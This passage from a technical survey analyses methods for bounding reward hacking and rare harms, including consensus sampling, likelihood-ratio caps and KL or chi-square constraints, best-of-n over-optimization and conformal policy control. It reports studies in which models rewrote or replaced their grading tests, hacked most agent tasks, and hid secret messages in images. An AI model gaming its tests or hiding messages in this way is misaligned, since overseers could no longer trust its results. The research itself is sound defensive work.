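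A toy simulation in the same paper went far better. The imitator used about half a million candidate models to learn how a travel agent picks restaurant features for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, about 4% of the client requests expected in that time, and no client quit. But the candidates included the true model, as the theorems also assume. In realistic cases they won't, and the paper offers no general way to estimate $w$, which is needed to set $\alpha$.

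Nobody has a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several networks might stand in for the leading candidates, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe could occur, since the networks might all fail to account for the same possibility. They also expect the method to limit how far an AI system can surpass people.

Other designs also have the agent ask for help but don't use an imitator. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), an agent acts by itself in situations similar to ones it has already asked about and asks a mentor otherwise. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent that maximizes reward directly. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as some large negative number, so after a long run of good rewards it sees anything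 unprecedented as a bad gamble. A mentor takes over when the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at nearly all times, and that the optimizer will not cause a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. The second result replaces the requirement to stay near the reference with a requirement not to do anything new before a mentor does. It too applies to an ideal agent that no computer can run, and an approximation can lose the guarantee. In Suwandi's counterexample, an approximate agent defers to its mentor exactly when the ideal one would, but still does not avoid the event that the ideal one avoids.

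### Sampling where several models agree

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with several models without knowing which, if any, are unsafe. They address harms that no inspection of an output can reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. A model that hides a message gives its own output a much higher probability than models that hide nothing, so comparing the models' probabilities can expose the message.

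Let there be $k$ models, $p_1,\dots,p_k$, and suppose at least $s$ of them are safe. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer $y$. It then sorts the probabilities that all $k$ models give to $y$, from the smallest, $p_{(1)}(y)$, to the largest, $p_{(k)}(y)$, and accepts the answer with probability

$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(y)}.$$

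After $R$ rounds without an acceptance, it abstains.

The guarantee is that for any set $U$ of unsafe answers, the probability of returning one is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. The proof is short. A round draws $y$ with probability equal to the denominator above, so it draws and accepts $y$ with probability equal to the numerator. Call the numerator $m(y)$. Over $R$ rounds, the probability of returning $y$ is at most $R\,m(y)$. Since $m(y)$ is the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities, it cannot exceed the average over any fixed group $S$ of $s$ models. Adding up over $U$ gives

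$$q(U)\;\le\;R\sum_{y\in U}m(y)\;\le\;R\,\frac{\sum_{j\in S}p_j(U)}{s},$$

and choosing the $s$ safest models as $S$ completes the proof.

The argument holds for single answers as well as sets, so consensus sampling obeys a likelihood-ratio cap of $R$ around the average of the safe models, even though nobody knows which models are safe. With $s=1$ and $R=1$, it returns each answer with probability equal to the lowest that any model assigns it, and otherwise abstains. The help-seeking imitator follows the same rule, except that it asks a question instead of abstaining.

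Suppose two support assistants are safe. One passes on 56% of tickets, fixes 42% and brushes off 2%, while the other passes on 50%, fixes 48% and brushes off 2%. A third assistant brushes off every ticket. Picking one of the three at random brushes off 35% of tickets. With $s=2$ and one round, consensus sampling brushes off 2% but abstains on 52%. With five rounds, it brushes off 4%, well below the guaranteed limit of 10%, and abstains on 3.8%.

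How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by at least 0.2, the probability of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. Bringing this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, and the bound on risk is then 44 times the safe models' average risk.

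In the first of two experiments, Kalai and colleagues used strings of 64 random bits, and one source's strings contained a hidden message of 1 to 16 bits. Consensus sampling suppressed longer messages more strongly. It had little to suppress when the message was one bit, because a safe source produces that bit by chance half the time.

The second used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in its image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 images that contained one. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

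Zero unsafe images from 30 prompts is still compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The test was also easy, as the paper says. The dishonest source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it stand out, and the two honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Two separately trained language models may share very little probability on any particular long answer, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. The method is better suited to short, tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

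Agreement also doesn't help with a fault that all the models share. Some jailbreak prompts, for example, work on many models at once. Similarly, if every model imitates people but gives a one-in-a-million probability to some simple behaviour that people never show, consensus sampling can return that behaviour up to $R$ times in a million. Like a cap, it limits how much the models' probability is amplified, but it doesn't reduce that probability to the zero it would be for people.

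A successor, *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, removes abstention. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the change. If all $R$ rounds fail, the algorithm returns one of the rejected answers, chosen according to the probabilities the models gave it. This adds a term to the bound,

$$(1-Z)^R\,\rho(U),$$

where $Z$ is the chance of accepting an answer in any one round and $\rho(U)$ is the risk of the fallback answer. The paper treats this term as negligible, but that requires $R$ to be large compared with $1/Z$. If $Z$ is one in a million and $R$ is 10, nearly every answer is a fallback and the bound on risk is hardly better than $\rho(U)$ alone.

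In the paper's simulations, an answer counts as safe if it came from a safe model. Averaged over all conditions, the original algorithm returned answers from safe models 12.6% of the time and from unsafe models 11.7% of the time, and abstained 75.8% of the time. The successor returned answers from safe models 77.4% of the time and from unsafe ones 22.6% of the time. A larger share of the successor's answers are safe, but for the same number of requests, it returns about twice as many answers from unsafe models.

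## How hackable each ball is

Even if the reference is completely trustworthy, a policy close to it can raise its proxy reward by hacking. How much of this is possible depends on the measure of closeness. Define the *hackability* of a ball $B$ as the largest rise in proxy reward that a policy in it can obtain with no rise in true reward:

$$H(B)=\sup\big\{\,\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathbb{E}_p[r]\;:\;q\in B,\;\;\mathbb{E}_q[v]\le\mathbb{E}_p[v]\,\big\}.$$

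If a policy in the ball gains more proxy reward than this, its true reward must have risen too.

In the support desk example, we again assume that a fix is really worth 1 point, a hand-off 0 and a brush-off −1. If each ball is just large enough to contain the KL-penalized assistant, hackability is 0.21 points under the cap of 4.5, 0.27 under the chi-square radius of 0.49 and 0.33 under the KL radius of 0.197 nats. The worst policy in the KL ball fixes 53% of problems and brushes off 13% of customers, which makes it exactly as good as the staff. The assistant's proxy gain is 0.35 points, more than all three figures, so it must be a real improvement. The three figures are fairly close because this proxy is never wrong by more than three points.

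### An error with a heavy tail

If the proxy's error $x$ is independent of the true reward under the reference, a policy can favour large errors without changing the true reward. Hackability is then the largest possible rise in the average error, and the earlier worst-case formulas apply with the error in place of the hidden cost.

Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^{1.5}$ for every $x\ge1$. Its mean is 3, its variance is infinite, and errors above any threshold $u\ge1$ average $3u$. Under a cap of 10, the worst policy samples only from the largest tenth of the reference's errors. These start at $10^{2/3}\approx4.64$ and average 13.9, so the hackability is $13.9-3=10.9$.

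In a chi-square or KL ball, a policy can reach a higher average error by concentrating on much rarer errors. The table gives the average error when a policy makes all errors above some threshold as common as the ball allows and scales down the probability of everything else.

| Errors exploited | Probability under the reference | Cap 10 | Chi-square 9 | KL 2.30 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.64 | 10% | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
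| Above 100 | 0.1% | 5.7 | 31.2 | 131 |
| Above 10,000 | One in a million | 3.3 | 93 | 6,100 |
| Above 1,000,000 | One in a billion | 3.0 | 288 | 389,000 |

In the first row, the worst policy is the same for all three balls. Under the cap, exploiting rarer errors produces a smaller average error, because their probability falls faster than their size grows. Under chi-square, the policy can raise a small probability $\varepsilon$ to about $3\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which here is $3/u^{0.75}$. Multiplying by $3u$ gives an average error of about $9u^{1/4}$, which grows without bound as $u$ increases. The KL column grows almost in proportion to the threshold, consistent with the heavy-tail theorem.

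Real scores usually have a maximum, and clipping the error at 10,000 makes all three worst cases finite, at about 13.7 under the cap, 62 under chi-square and over 2,000 under KL. A lighter tail also narrows the gap. With the $1/x^3$ tail used earlier, only the worst case under KL is infinite.

### Hacks the reference already commits

A cap limits how much more common a hack can become, so it helps little if the hack is already fairly common. Suppose the reference hacks once in 1,000 samples and hacks score highest on the proxy. A quantilizer with $t=1{,}000$ keeps only the highest-scoring thousandth of the reference's behaviour, so it always hacks. The table shows the largest possible share of hacks for several sizes of ball, along with best-of-n for $n=t$.

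| $t$ | Cap $t$ | Best of $t$ draws | Chi-square $t-1$ | KL $\ln t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 43% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% | 32% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 100% |

The cap has a large advantage at 10 and none at 1,000.

Best-of-n shows what this does to the true reward. Let each answer's true reward equal its proxy rank $u$, between 0 and 1, except that the top thousandth are hacks worth nothing. The average true reward is then

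$$\int_0^{0.999}u\cdot n u^{n-1}\,du=\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.999^{\,n+1}.$$

It rises from 0.50 with one draw to a peak of 0.94 with 31 draws, then falls back to 0.50 with about 690 draws and to 0.37 with 1,000.

Best-of-N can do badly even when the reward model is accurate on average. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases in which best-of-N falls short of the best policy by at least a constant times $\min\{1,\epsilon\sqrt N\}$, where $\epsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference. The square root arises because the reward model can overrate a bad answer by $\epsilon\sqrt N$ and, if the reference gives that answer with probability $1/N$, this adds only $\epsilon^2$ to the mean squared error. The answer still appears among the $N$ draws about 63% of the time. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and 2,500 draws, the overrating can reach half a point.

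### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and tracked its scores as policies moved away from the starting model. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes the result, gold reward rises like the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. The curve they fitted for reinforcement learning is

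$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain returns to zero at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. So whatever the constants, a policy at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak has lost everything it gained.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the logarithm may not mean much.

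The 2022 experiments also give reasons not to treat KL as a measure of hacking. According to the forum summary *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. Adding a KL penalty did not change a policy's gold reward at a given KL divergence, so in that setup the penalty could limit how far a policy moved from the reference but could not make a given distance any safer.

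### Choosing when to stop

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study methods that sample several answers and use the proxy to choose one. They call the point after which more optimization lowers the true reward the *hacking threshold*. They test best-of-n and two variants:

- Soft best-of-n picks at random among the $n$ draws, giving each a weight of $e^{\lambda r}$.
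- Best-of-Poisson keeps the best of a random number of draws, which is one plus a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$.

Best-of-Poisson closely approximates the optimum of KL-penalized training. When proxy rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, it reaches the same average proxy reward with at most 0.007 nats of extra KL divergence. Its likelihood ratio at rank $u$ is $(\mu u+1)e^{\mu(u-1)}$, which is also capped at $\mu+1$, the average number of draws.

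To find the hacking threshold, a developer collects proxy and true scores for a batch of answers, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and solves for the number of draws at which the true reward stops rising. For best-of-n the condition is

$$\int_0^1 v(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0,$$

where $v(u)$ is the true reward at rank $u$. In the example with one hack in 1,000, the solution is the peak at 31 draws. For soft best-of-n, the developer raises $\lambda$ until rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the answers it selects.

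Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average true reward has at most one peak or trough. This is too general. Suppose answers in the top half by proxy rank are good, except hacks that rank between the top thousandth and the top millionth. Best-of-10 returns a good answer 99% of the time, best-of-10,000 about 1% of the time, and best-of-ten-million almost always. The theorem holds when true reward rises with proxy rank up to some point and falls after it. Without that assumption, a developer who finds one peak can't rule out others.

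In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more draws, soft best-of-n with a tuned $\lambda$ earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. A more realistic experiment used 12,600 answers per prompt from a small Pythia model. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the true scores, and small proxies were trained on its preferences, with 25% of the labels wrong in some runs. When best-of-n's true reward rose and then fell, tuned soft best-of-n stayed at the peak. Some proxies were misleading from the start, and the best choice in those cases was to use the reference unchanged.

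The method needs true scores for the calibration batch, and it cannot allow for hacks that are too rare to appear there.

Hsu and colleagues compared a KL penalty's exponential weighting with a chi-square penalty's linear weighting, using up to 1,024 draws on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Exponential weighting, like best-of-n, often raised accuracy and then lowered it. With linear weighting, accuracy levelled off early and did not collapse. One reason is that when weights are proportional to the score, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed the highest score divided by the average. If scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5, no answer can become more than twice as likely, however many draws there are.

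### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (*From Curiosity to Caution*, 2026) keep drawing more answers but change how they score them. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's prediction error on a new answer indicates how unfamiliar that answer is, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the proxy reward before picking the highest-scoring answer.

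The experiments tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 draws. Each cell shows the accuracy at the best number of draws, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Familiarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
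| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the damage from extra draws on all three benchmarks. But on the two harder ones, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, which suggests the reward model did more harm than good there. Some of the penalty's benefit may also come from lowering the rank of answers in the wrong format. In one example, a long wrong answer fell from 1st to 996th out of 1,000, which Yu and colleagues think was probably because it did not follow the required format.

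The penalty helps by lowering the rank of hacks that look unusual, but it does not make the ball smaller, since best-of-512 still allows a likelihood ratio of up to 512. The network learns from the reference's own answers, so a hack that the reference produces regularly will probably not register as unusual, and the penalty will do little to stop it.

### How clean present references are

If a reference hacks with probability $h$ and hacks score highest, a cap of $1/h$ is enough to permit a policy that only hacks. So $h$ limits how large a cap can safely be, and recent measurements of $h$ vary widely.

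*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) asked models to combine given numbers into a target number, but also let them rewrite the problem or the test that checked it. Only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the reinforcement learning. All of these solutions passed the test, but 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, did so by cheating. The models still hacked almost never after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate to 96%, while Llama 3.1-8B's stayed near zero. For a reference that hacks at the 1.2% rate of o4-mini's solutions, the critical cap is about 83.

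Other models hack far more often. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Across all the agents tested, judges classed 57.1% of final submissions as reward hacking, and a prompt warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. For a reference that hacks at that 57.1% rate, even a cap of 1.8 permits a policy that always hacks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that the open model gpt-oss-20b often hacks simple single-turn tasks before any training that rewards it.

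It also matters whether a developer counts attempted hacks or only successful ones. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models edit the code that graded them. From the first training step, the models tried to rewrite the tests in a large share of their attempts. Most of these hacks failed because the models' own solutions could not pass the new tests. After about 25 steps, the models learned to replace the tests with print statements, and successful hacking became dominant. A developer who counted only successful hacks at the start would have greatly underestimated how prone the reference was to hacking.

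A model that seems to be hacking may instead have misunderstood the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put models in simple grid worlds without explaining the goal. In one world, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. In another, telling a Qwen model its goal raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0, although a stronger Qwen model reached 48.4 without being told.

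*EvilGenie* (2025) found hacking in all three proprietary coding agents it tested. It also found that hacking trended downward over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that it had moved to harder problems. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes Qwen models as very slow to learn hacks unless asked to look for them, while GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new coding problems much more readily.

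A low starting rate does not guarantee safety. For Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers secretly rewarded a one-billion-parameter model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of stories before training and 47.7% after 100 steps, about 300 times as often. A policy could make this change with a KL divergence of only 2.4 nats. A cap of 10 would have stopped it at 1.6%, and a chi-square radius of 9 at about 12%. (The starting rates are all multiples of 1/640, so this one may rest on a single story.)

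Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe, but the experiment does not show this for very rare hacks, because a run of 100 steps with 128 samples each has only about a 1.3% chance of including a one-in-a-million behaviour.

The starting rate also doesn't determine how soon hacking takes over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems and recorded when at least half of a model's samples were hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point. Models reached it sooner with more samples per problem, probably because rare hacks were then easier to discover. Changing the order of the problems could delay it considerably. The runs normally had a KL penalty, but its weight was 0.001 and rewards went up to 3.5, so it could hardly have prevented the hacking.

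This evidence suggests that a cap of 10 around a current model would give real protection on tasks where the model hacks less than once in 1,000 samples, but that no useful cap would do so on tasks like those in *BAITBENCH*.

### Measuring the errors that optimization finds

The best way to choose between the measures would be to find out how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, among the actions that optimization reaches. Kwa and colleagues measured rewards, not errors, and mostly on unoptimized text.

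Language models make a better test possible, because a developer can calculate the probability that both the reference and the optimized policy give to any answer. The developer could sample from the optimized policy, have independent judges score the answers, and estimate the reference's tail with

$$\Pr_{a\sim p}\big(x(a)>u\big)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x(a)>u\}\right],$$

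where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If an error has probability one in a million under the reference and 10% under the optimized policy, 1,000 samples from the optimized policy contain about 100 examples. The reference would need about a million samples to produce one. Samples from several stages of training would help, since the estimate comes out too low if the optimized policy misses some of the large errors.

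If the tail of the error distribution were close to $1/x^{1.5}$, a cap would be preferable. If it were close to $1/x^3$, chi-square would also be reasonable, and if large errors became rarer faster than exponentially, KL would do about as well. If the worst errors were common under the reference, cleaning up the reference would matter more than the choice of measure.

Deng and colleagues plan to release their data, which include over 19 million labelled samples. The data could show how rare hacks are before training and how much training amplifies them, but not whether errors have heavy tails, because no hack in that experiment can earn more than 3.5 points. Testing for heavy tails would require rewards with a much wider range, such as trading profits, and judges able to recognize the harm.

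## How conservative each ball is, and how to set its size

A smaller ball leaves less room for hacking, but also less room for improvement. How much improvement is lost depends on where it would come from. A likelihood-ratio cap prevents little improvement if the reference gives many answers that are somewhat better than its average, but it can rule out nearly all of the value if most of that value lies in rare successes.

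### The gain from a normally distributed reward

Suppose proxy rewards are normally distributed under the reference, and let $z$ be an answer's reward in standard deviations above the mean. The largest gain in each ball is given by the same formulas as the worst-case harm, with reward in place of cost. The radii are again 10, 9 and 2.30 nats.

Under the cap, the best policy is the quantilizer, which makes every answer above $z=1.28$ ten times as likely and never gives the rest. Its gain is the average of the top tenth of a normal distribution. This equals the curve's height at 1.28 divided by 0.1, or $0.1755/0.1\approx1.75$ standard deviations.

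Under chi-square, the likelihood ratio $L$ rises in a straight line with the reward. The line $L=1+3z$ would give a gain of 3, but it assigns negative probabilities to answers below $z=-1/3$. The best valid policy is

$$L(z)=10.9\,(z-0.95)_+,$$

where the two constants make $L$ average 1 and $L^2$ average 10 under the reference. Its gain is 1.87.

Under KL, as with a normally distributed harm, the best policy shifts the whole bell curve up by $s=\sqrt{2\ln 10}\approx2.15$. Its ratio is $L(z)=e^{sz-s^2/2}$.

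| Proxy reward $z$ | Ratio, cap 10 | Ratio, chi-square 9 | Ratio, KL 2.30 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 22 | 63 |
| 4 | 10 | 33 | 534 |
| Average gain | 1.75 | 1.87 | 2.15 |

The cap allows 82% of the gain that KL allows, but it limits the probability of a harm that is one-in-a-million under the reference to 0.001%, compared with 0.3% under chi-square and 20% under KL. A developer who wants the missing reward can raise the cap to about 25. This gives the same gain as KL, 2.15, and limits the probability of that harm to 0.0025%.

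Larger caps bring diminishing returns. The gain is 2.67 at a cap of 100, 3.37 at 1,000 and 3.96 at 10,000. Raising the cap from 10 to 10,000 allows a thousand times as much harm but only slightly more than doubles the reward.

The comparison changes if the three balls have to give the same guarantee. Suppose a harm with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy must have a chance of at most one in 100,000 under the new one. A cap of 10 achieves this. A chi-square ball has to shrink to a radius of 0.000081, and a KL ball to 0.000014 nats. The largest gains are then 0.009 and 0.005 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 under the cap. The cap is therefore by far the least restrictive choice for a developer who needs the ball alone to limit rare harms.

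### Rare successes

Suppose the reference solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, and its other answers are worthless. A cap applies to every set of answers, good or bad, so with $t=10$ the new policy can solve the problem at most once in 1,000 tries. The chi-square ball allows a success rate of 3%, and the KL ball allows 32%.

To solve the problem 90% of the time, a policy needs a cap of 9,000, a chi-square radius of about 8,100 or a KL budget of 7.96 nats. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference could then happen up to 0.9% of the time with the cap, 9% with the chi-square ball and 62% with the KL ball. The cap still permits the least harm for the same success rate, but few people would accept a 0.9% chance of a disaster.

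When a problem has only right and wrong answers, the reference must succeed at least 10% of the time for any of the three balls to contain a policy that always succeeds, and that rate is enough for all three. The closest such policy is the reference restricted to its correct answers, which fits inside the balls under the same condition as the quantilizer used earlier to match the radii.

How much a cap hurts performance in practice depends on how much of the benefit of training comes from successes rarer than that. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly "converts rare successes into reliable behaviour". If that view is right, a cap limits the main effect people want from training.

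With repeated sampling, a model can solve many problems that it usually fails on a single attempt. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested a coding model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each, and 56% with 250 attempts each, where one success was enough. If the model solves an issue once in 250 attempts, a policy with a cap of 10 can solve it at most 4% of the time.

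*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds that very low single-attempt success rates are common across 128 mathematics problems, and that their distribution near zero resembles a power law. It finds the same pattern across 159 harmful prompts, where success means getting a model to break its safety rules. Suppose the share of problems with a success rate below $x$ is proportional to $x^{0.3}$. Raising every success rate tenfold then halves the share below any given low rate. If the harmful prompts follow the same curve, the same increase also halves the share of prompts that almost never work.

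It is harder to tell how far actual training raises these probabilities. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and also tested it on other tasks. On one of these, BoxNet, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

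Both changes could fit within a cap of 10. If the original model solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts on average, it has a 19% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. A success rate ten times higher raises that chance to 87%. On most of the mathematics tests, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell after training, so training can also make rare successes rarer.

The same experiments compared how the two models reasoned. In 12.7% of its responses, the trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. On one coding question, 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used the new strategy. This may not be a new ability, because the original model could have used the strategy up to 17% of the time and still not shown it in 16 responses. The true increase may therefore be only fourfold.

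In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how the starting probability affects learning by training models to produce a particular film quotation. They rewarded only the complete quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned it after a plateau of 40 training steps, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did. Capping the probability at 10 times its starting value would have limited the first model to about 35%, while a cap of 29 times would have let it succeed every time.

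The result depends on the reward. Clay and colleagues found that a reward for partial progress can teach behavior that the original model almost never shows. For the quotation, they gave text more reward the fewer edits it needed to match the target. A cap would prevent most of this improvement, even if the new behavior were safe. When good answers are common, a modest cap gives most of the available reward, but when success is rare, the developer has to accept a much larger cap or find a better reference.

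### Two meanings of "conservative"

People call a ball conservative when it excludes good policies, and a bound conservative when it is far higher than the harm that would actually occur. The support example in the first section had a conservative bound, with a worst-case harm of 0.09 when the true figure might be 0.01.

The worst policy in a ball can differ from the policy that earns the most proxy reward, as an example with normally distributed scores shows. Suppose the disaster consists of the highest-scoring one-millionth of the reference's answers. The table compares the two policies for each ball.

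| Ball | Disaster probability, worst policy | Disaster probability, highest-reward policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cap 10 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Chi-square 9 | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| KL 2.30 nats | 20% | 0.46% |

For the policy an optimizer would choose, the KL bound is about 45 times too high and the chi-square bound about 70 times too high. These bounds are set by the worst policy, which uses its whole budget to make the disaster more likely, while the highest-reward policy uses most of its budget on good answers that are much more common. The cap's bound is exact here, but it would be too high if the disaster had an average proxy score, because the quantilizer would then never choose it.

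If the bound on harm is too high, it can lead a developer to choose too small a ball. A developer who relied only on the worst case might cut the KL budget to 0.000014 nats, even though the highest-reward policy at a much larger radius would be acceptable. Better information about the harm, or about which policy training will reach, can remedy this. When the ball excludes the good policies, better information about the harm helps only if it justifies a larger ball.

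Another remedy is to narrow what the worst case may include. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) study robust versions of DPO, the method that trains directly on human comparisons. Earlier versions were designed to handle changes in the entire dataset, so the worst case could put a lot of weight on prompts and answers that hardly ever occur. They argue that this can slow improvement on the data the model actually sees.

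One method keeps the prompts and answers fixed and puts a chi-square ball of radius $\rho$ around the raters' preferences. If raters prefer the first answer with probability $u$, this probability can shift by at most $\sqrt{\rho\,u(1-u)}$ within the ball. With $u=0.7$ and $\rho=0.1$, the shifted probability ranges from about 0.56 to 0.84. The resulting training objective penalizes a model for being confident about pairs on which raters disagree.

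The method is less conservative because it allows for noisy ratings but not for a harm in an unfamiliar answer that no rater saw. If the dataset has only one yes-or-no rating for each pair, the ball shrinks to a point and the method becomes ordinary DPO, unless the developer adds some uncertainty to the ratings by hand.

### Setting the cap from the reference's record

If the reference's average harm is $\kappa$ and the developer will accept an average of $\kappa_{\max}$, a cap of $\kappa_{\max}/\kappa$ is safe. For example, if the staff brush off 2% of tickets and the company will accept 5%, it can use a cap of 2.5.

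In reality, the company has only a sample of tickets. If it estimates the harm of many policies from that sample and picks the least conservative one that looks safe, it will tend to pick a policy whose harm the sample understates. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that accounts for this selection. The method uses a record of harm under the reference, whereas Gillen's calculates $t$ from a generalization bound.

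Suppose the company has an aggressive assistant that passes on 9.4% of tickets, fixes 63.4% and brushes off 27.2%. The company also has 1,000 staff tickets, of which 20 ended in a brush-off. A brush-off counts as 1 unit of harm, the maximum for any ticket.

1. Clip the ratio. For a clipping level $\tau$, limit each of the assistant's probabilities to $\tau$ times the staff's, then rescale so that they add up to 1:

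$$q_\tau(a)=\frac{\min\{q(a),\,\tau\,p(a)\}}{\psi(\tau)},\qquad \psi(\tau)=\sum_a\min\{q(a),\,\tau\,p(a)\}.$$

2. Reweight the record. Give each past ticket the weight $w_i=q_\tau(a_i)/p(a_i)$, so that the staff's tickets represent what the clipped assistant would do. Then add an imaginary ticket with the largest possible weight, $w_{\max}$, and the greatest possible harm, $M$.

3. Choose the largest clipping level. Start with a very small $\tau$, which gives the reference itself, and raise it until the estimate exceeds the limit. Every level up to the chosen one must satisfy

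$$\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i+w_{\max}M}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\le\kappa_{\max}.$$

4. Sample by rejection. Draw an action from the aggressive assistant and accept it with probability $\min\{1,\tau p(a)/q(a)\}$. After a rejection, draw again.

With these numbers, the search stops at $\tau\approx1.82$. The assistant then accepts every hand-off and every fix that it draws, but only 13% of the brush-offs. After rescaling, it hands off 12% of tickets, fixes 83% and brushes off 4.8%. Its average proxy reward is 0.92, twice the staff's. The company can change its tolerance without retraining the assistant, because the whole adjustment happens when the assistant picks an action.

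Rescaling raises all the clipped probabilities, so the largest ratio can exceed the clipping level $\tau$, reaching as high as $\tau/\psi(\tau)$, which is 2.38 here. This is slightly below the ideal 2.5 because of the imaginary ticket. With only 100 tickets in the same proportions, the method would allow a ratio of 1.69 and brush-offs on 3.4% of tickets.

When the company can calculate the weights exactly, Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm is at most

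$$\kappa_{\max}+\max\{\kappa_{\max},\,M-\kappa_{\max}\}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average relative change in the clipping level when one record replaces another. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the company's 5% limit becomes a guarantee of about 6%. The extra term is a bigger problem for rare disasters. With a limit of one in a million, even an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 raises the guarantee to about one in a thousand.

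Limiting the risk of rare disasters also requires a very long record. Even if no past ticket was harmful, the imaginary ticket adds about $t/n$ to the estimate, so certifying a limit of one in a million with a final ratio of 10 takes about 10 million harmless tickets. The earlier calculation required 30 million because it gave 95% confidence, whereas this guarantee holds on average over possible records.

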